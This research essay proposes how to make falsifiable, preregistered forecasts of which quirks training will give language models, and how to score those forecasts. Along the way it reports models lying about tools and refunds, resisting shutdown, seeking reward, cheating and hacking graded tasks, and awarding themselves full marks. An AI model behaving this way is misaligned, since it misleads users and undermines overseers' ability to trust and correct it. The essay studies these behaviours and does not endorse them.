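The forecast for lying about tools would have been just as accurate whether the cause was a badly designed reward, the fine-tuning data or a less honest character. Like any test of a finished model, a simulation measures an existing disposition but doesn't show why training produced it. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly write that they don't yet have a good explanation for why DeepSeek's model switches to Russian.

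The same measurements could help explain where a quirk came from if developers also made them during training. OpenAI says it tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning. Developers could replay the same conversations with copies of a model saved at different stages to see when a fault first became common. Because the prompts would stay the same, a change in what users ask could not explain the difference. If lying about tools jumped during one stage, investigators could focus on the data and rewards used in that stage. They would still have to change the suspected data or reward and retrain the model to find out whether it was the cause.

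## What would a falsifiable account of disposition formation have to state?

Anthropic said that training in business skills had contributed to the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose someone generalized this to "Business training makes models dishonest." Supporters of this claim could explain away almost any result. If a newly trained model stayed honest, they could reply that it started from a different base model, that honesty training came afterwards, or that it was dishonest in some way nobody had measured. An account of how dispositions form is falsifiable only if it rules out such replies in advance, which means meeting seven requirements.

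### The inputs

A forecaster has to name the base model, the data, the rewards and the order of training, because each can change the outcome. To isolate the effect of the model, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo 2 on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired repetitions, and the two versions still turned out differently. Order seems to matter too, judging by Tice and colleagues' results with documents about misaligned AI.

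The claim "Reinforcement learning makes models pursue reward" does not specify which models it covers or how much training they need. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow during a training run for o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in a training course, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, whose developers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. That contradicts the claim as worded, but a supporter could answer that Olmo 3 is too small or had too little of this training. A better version would specify model size and amount of training, so that one suitable model could prove it wrong: "In any open model with at least 30 billion parameters, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on automatically graded coding problems, after supervised fine-tuning, will widen the grader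 gap."

### The behaviour and how to score it

The prediction "the model will become less honest" is too easy to confirm, because a motivated reader can find some dishonesty in almost any long transcript. "The model will tell customers that it has sent a refund when the payment log shows none" is a much better prediction, because two people checking the same log would nearly always agree on whether it came true.

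Most quirks leave no such log. Ye and colleagues define each behaviour by a detailed written rubric and a fixed set of prompts, most of which don't mention the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then scores each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 by how clearly it shows the behaviour. A forecaster who uses this method has to fix the rubric, the prompts and the judge before training, because a stricter judge would produce a lower rate from the same answers.

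### Direction and size

A falsifiable account would have to state the direction and size of a change in behavior. For example, it could predict that business training will raise the rate at which the model lies about refunds from 2% to between 10% and 30%, which would be wrong if the measured rate fell outside that range. If it predicted only that the training will affect how often the model lies, it would be correct whether the lies increased or decreased.

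The reward account, as people usually give it, offers no way to calculate such a range. The developers of a model called Beam propose one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), borrowing from population genetics. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For each batch of training, they estimate how much more strongly the model will favour a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale:

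gain = κη · π · *Ā*

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, *Ā* is how far those answers score above the average, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose two habits both score half a standard deviation above average, but one appears in 10% of answers after fine-tuning and the other in 0.1%. The common habit's share initially rises 100 times as fast, in percentage points. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the model already shows a behaviour as well as how highly that behaviour scores.

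Beam's developers found that they could predict changes more accurately by combining the two than by using the starting rate alone, and they compare predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Such a comparison tests the formula only if researchers take κη from earlier runs and make their predictions before the later runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It presents a way to measure the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

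### Where the behaviour should not appear

No number of honest answers could refute the claim that business training "can make a model dishonest in some contexts." The claim would be easier to refute if it included the prediction that copies trained on the same exercises, but rewarded only for honest deals, will lie no more than they did before the training.

Reinforcement learning suggests a more general condition. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple model, in effect a table of probabilities for a limited set of answers. It rewarded answers for their quality and varied how closely a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when good answers tended to have it, and rarer when bad answers did. But if no answer displayed the trait, it could neither increase nor decrease. By this reasoning, a reward for playfulness could not make goblins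 common in a model that never mentioned one during training.

The condition that a behaviour must occur before reward can strengthen it is less certain to hold for a language model, which uses the same parameters for all its answers. Strengthening one behaviour can strengthen another that never occurred in training, as when a model trained on insecure code praised Hitler. A supporter of the reward account could still predict that a particular quirk will appear only if it occurred in a training answer. If the quirk appeared without having done so, direct reward could not explain it.

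### A null forecast to beat

A forecast supports an account only if it does better than a null forecast, which anyone could make without the account. Someone who predicted, without looking at the data, that fine-tuning would make a model resist shutdown more often would have been right for about two thirds of the datasets that Ye and colleagues tested for this. The null forecast might be that the rate of resistance will stay the same, or that it will change as much as it usually does after harmless training.

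Ye and colleagues count a behaviour only if its score after training exceeds the top of the 95% range for the original model. This guards against measurement noise, but not against changes that any fine-tuning would cause. A forecaster could address both problems by predicting that training on business exercises will raise the rate of false refund claims by at least 10 percentage points more than training on the same number of cookery exercises. OpenAI found with its registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 that simple null predictions can be hard to beat.

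### A result on which rival accounts disagree

The prediction that a model rewarded for profit will lie in negotiations can't distinguish the reward account from the character account, because both allow for it. A falsifiable character account would have to state a prediction that the reward account gives no reason to expect, such as that the model will also lie about whether its code works.

Recent evidence shows how much accounts can differ about where a habit will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It learned to cheat and hack on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot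 unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. By contrast, training on insecure code had made models misbehave on many subjects.

*RL creates split personas* argues, without new experiments, that enough reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in a given context. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist thinks that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, spread from training to ordinary use, but elaborate plans to achieve a goal do not.

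These two accounts predict different effects from rewarding playful language under only one system prompt. The habit should mostly stay with that prompt if personas depend on context, but spread to others if playful wording is a reflex. Mentions of goblins did spread, which fits the second account better. But OpenAI had published that result before Nostalgebraist wrote, so an advance test would need another reward of this kind.

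### A date before the run

Researchers could meet the last requirement by filing their forecasts with an outside registry before training begins, but not by writing in the finished paper that they "had suspected" the result. The registry should also record how many forecasts they made, since otherwise they could file 50 and mention only those that came true.

### The goblin explanation as a forecast

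Before a new training run, OpenAI could have turned its explanation of the goblins into a forecast that meets all seven requirements. The figures here are invented:

| Requirement | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Training starts from a named copy of the model, saved after supervised fine-tuning. It then goes through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a listed set of prompts and rewards. The Nerdy reward applies to 5% of the prompts, always with the Nerdy system prompt. |
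| Behaviour and scoring | The measure is the share of answers that mention a goblin or gremlin when the user has not, over 100,000 ordinary prompts without the Nerdy system prompt. |
| Direction and size | In at least 8 of 10 runs, the share rises from 5 in 10,000 to between 10 and 20 in 10,000. |
| Where it should not appear | In at least 8 of 10 runs without the Nerdy reward, the share stays below 7 in 10,000. |
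| Null forecast | The share stays at 5 in 10,000 in all runs. |
| Rival accounts | If the habit depends on context, it increases only with the Nerdy prompt. If another reward is responsible, it increases just as much without the Nerdy reward. |
| Date | OpenAI registers the forecast before the first of the 1,000 steps. |

At 5 in 10,000, the test would produce about 50 mentions, and chance alone would rarely push that above 70, so a rise to 100 or more would clearly be a real increase. The forecast also separates two claims that the original explanation combines: that the reward caused the habit, and that the habit transferred beyond the Nerdy prompt. If the share rose only with that prompt, the habit would not have transferred, but the reward could still have caused it.

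This forecast concerns a quirk that people had already seen. A test of new quirks needs a list of candidates.

### A sealed test with an open recipe

Olmo 3 would suit such a test, because outsiders can examine its data and restart training from its saved copies. They shouldn't simply repeat the published recipe, since forecasters could look up how the finished model behaves. They could make a few changes to its post-training instead, such as having a different model write the example answers and adding a reward for short replies. The test could then work as follows:

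1. The organisers publish the changed recipe, including the data and the code that calculates rewards.
2. They compile a register of 20 candidate quirks. Supporters of each of the four general origin accounts propose four after studying the recipe, and the organisers draw the other four at random from catalogues of other models' quirks.
3. For each quirk, they fix the prompts, the rubric, the judge and the rate at which it counts as present.
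4. Each forecaster gives every quirk a probability. The organisers keep the forecasts private but publish a hash of the file, a short string calculated from its contents that would change if anyone edited it.
5. They train 10 models on the changed recipe and 10 on the original, each with a different random seed (a number that determines the random choices made during training).
6. People who haven't seen the forecasts score all 20 models, and the organisers then publish every forecast and result.

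The four random candidates help show whether the forecasters can recognise quirks that the recipe gives no reason to expect. The 10 models trained on the original recipe show which quirks would have appeared anyway.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, or average squared error, suits this test. Suppose that in one run two of the 20 quirks appear. One forecaster gave each of those two 60% and each of the other 18 5%:

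(2 × 0.4² + 18 × 0.05²) ÷ 20 = 0.365 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.018

Another forecaster gave every quirk 10%:

(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) ÷ 20 = 1.8 ÷ 20 = 0.09

Lower scores are better. Because 10% of the 20 quirks appeared, a forecaster who gives them all the same probability can score no better than 0.09. The first forecaster did better by knowing which quirks to expect. If that forecaster had put 60% on two quirks that didn't appear and 5% on the two that did, the score would have been about 0.128, worse than the uniform forecast.

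Someone choosing two quirks at random would pick the right pair once in 190 attempts. But some quirks are much more common than others, so a forecaster could do well by knowing only what assistants are usually like. A tougher null forecast would give each quirk the rate at which it has appeared in similar models. One register is also a small test. If only one of the two 60% forecasts had been right, the score would have been 0.073, not far below 0.09. The organisers would need several registers, for different recipes, to say with much confidence that one account forecasts better than another.

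### Quirks missing from the register

A score of 0.018 would be unchanged if the models had also started talking about goblins, a quirk nobody had listed. One remedy is to add an entry for the possibility that at least one unlisted quirk will appear, and score it like the others. This tests whether forecasters know how incomplete their list is.

The organisers should also report coverage, the share of all the quirks they found that were on the register. Searchers who haven't seen the register would look for quirks with a fixed budget, because a longer search would find more. If they found four quirks in addition to the two on the register, coverage would be one third.

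It is possible to combine the two by treating each missing quirk as if the forecaster had given it 0%, which adds 1 to the total:

(0.365 + 4) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.182

Penalising forecasters for omissions makes sense when they write their own lists. A forecaster could include 5,000 words to be sure of covering "goblin", but would have to give nearly all of them tiny probabilities, and a 0.1% forecast for "goblin" would earn hardly any credit. With a shared register, the penalty would fall on every forecaster for the organisers' omissions, so coverage is better scored separately.

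### Sixty runs from the same model

All this assumes that someone could, in principle, know enough to make a good forecast. But small accidents early in training may determine which quirk appears, and then no account could predict it from the training recipe. In October, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reported an experiment that gives this objection some support.

Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself, such as questions about its welfare. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. It then chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each answer, without being given any criteria, and that number was used as the reward in training. In 30 runs, when asking for the number, Zhong told the model that it was being trained and could use this chance to shape itself. In another 30, Zhong only asked for a rating. Every run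 started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

All 60 trained models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed humanlike feelings, and others expressed love for the universe, sounded like Party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated words. One type learned to say that its answer was a complete draft deserving full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained ones gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

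Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear what made the runs diverge. The original model always denied having feelings or consciousness, while many trained copies said they had them. But many of those copies also tended to answer "Yes" to any question, so Zhong also reports the results without the models that said yes excessively.

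The experiment probably exaggerates how unpredictable ordinary training is. A commercial developer's scorer stays much the same from run to run, which should pull the runs in similar directions. In this experiment the model was its own scorer, so the scorer changed during training, and a chance preference in the early ratings could reinforce itself. The runs could also be "somewhat different" and still have traits in common, since any two models differ when described in enough detail.

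### Forecasting a distribution

A forecaster can deal with this randomness by predicting how often an outcome will occur across runs. Someone could have predicted that between 20 and 40 of Zhong's 60 models would claim feelings while still answering "No" to questions such as "Are you made of wood?", and that more would do so when told that they could shape themselves. Nobody could be expected to say which run would produce the Guardian Angel of China. Either forecast could have turned out wrong. A forecast that the runs would have no common outcome would also have been wrong if 50 of them had ended up as Party loyalists.

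Researchers often discard the information needed to check such forecasts. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), on reinforcement learning models in biology, notes that people train these models repeatedly with different seeds, then usually reduce the results to a single figure such as the best or average performance. It also suggests that runs could diverge because a system can keep returning to an earlier choice even when other options are better, and so develop a bias that was never explicitly rewarded.

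Randomness also limits how good a score can be. If a quirk appears in a share *q* of runs and the forecaster gives it probability *p*, the average Brier score for that quirk is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can reduce only the first part. For a quirk that appears in 30% of runs, the second part is 0.21, so even a perfect account would score 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 10% would score 0.25. Judging an account against a score of zero would be unfair when the outcome varies this much. Some of the effects Ye and colleagues found did not recur on retraining, even with the same data.

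The organisers have to estimate *q* from a limited number of runs. If a quirk doesn't appear in five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). After 60 runs without a case, that limit falls to about 5%. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a quirk that nearly always appears from one that rarely does, but not a 30% rate from a 40% rate.

A company can't learn from a 30% forecast whether the one model it releases has the quirk, so it still has to test the finished model. The forecast is useful earlier, when the company is choosing between training recipes.

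### Secrecy, cost and forecasts that change the outcome

Outsiders can't forecast the effects of a recipe they haven't seen, but a company could ask its own staff for forecasts. Publishing a hash of the forecasts would prove that they existed by a certain date without revealing the recipe. Someone independent would still have to check that the company had trained the model as described. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes how this kind of outside review can go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how AI was speeding up the company's research, but some readers complained that the published study lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had redacted data from it. For forecasts of quirks, though, a company could publish the probabilities and the measured rates while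 showing the recipe only to the evaluator.

The compute needed to test a forecast depends on which training stage it concerns. Ten pretraining runs like those of Tice and colleagues would take about 200,000 H100 hours, even though their models were fairly small. Testing forecasts about post-training would take much less compute, because every run could start from the same pretrained model. Developers may also be doing many of the necessary runs already. Beam's developers did 318 post-training runs and could have registered forecasts for some of them with little extra work, although runs with different recipes are less useful for measuring the effects of chance than runs that differ only in their seeds.

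A forecast can also prevent the outcome it describes. If staff read that a dataset will probably make the model dishonest, they should remove the dataset, and then nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. A company could test the forecast by training a smaller, unreleased version of the model on the original data, though the smaller model may react differently.

Published forecasts could have the opposite effect. *selection pressures on lm personas* argues that when a persona becomes well known, more text about it enters later training data and more users expect to see it. Its example is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that later turned up in Meta's Llama models. A widely discussed forecast that the next ChatGPT will talk about pigeons could help make it true. The organisers can avoid this by publishing only the hash until training ends. Goblins are no longer a good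 candidate for a register, because models trained on recent web text may have read that ChatGPT likes them.

### What developers would have to disclose

Before a training run, a developer would publish how many forecasts it had made and the hashes of two files, one containing the forecasts and the other containing the register and its scoring rules. It would also state how many runs it planned and how it would choose which model to release. Otherwise it could train ten models and report only the one that matched the forecasts. An outside evaluator would get the starting model, the data and any filters applied to it, the rewards, and the order of the training stages.

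After the run, the developer would open both files and publish the rate of every quirk on the register, including those that never appeared, along with any unlisted quirks the search found. It would give the rates before and after each stage of training, because a forecast about reinforcement learning can't be checked using only figures from the finished assistant. The evaluator would also need a log of every change staff made during training. If staff replaced a reward halfway through, the developer should report the forecast as untested, because it would no longer describe the run.
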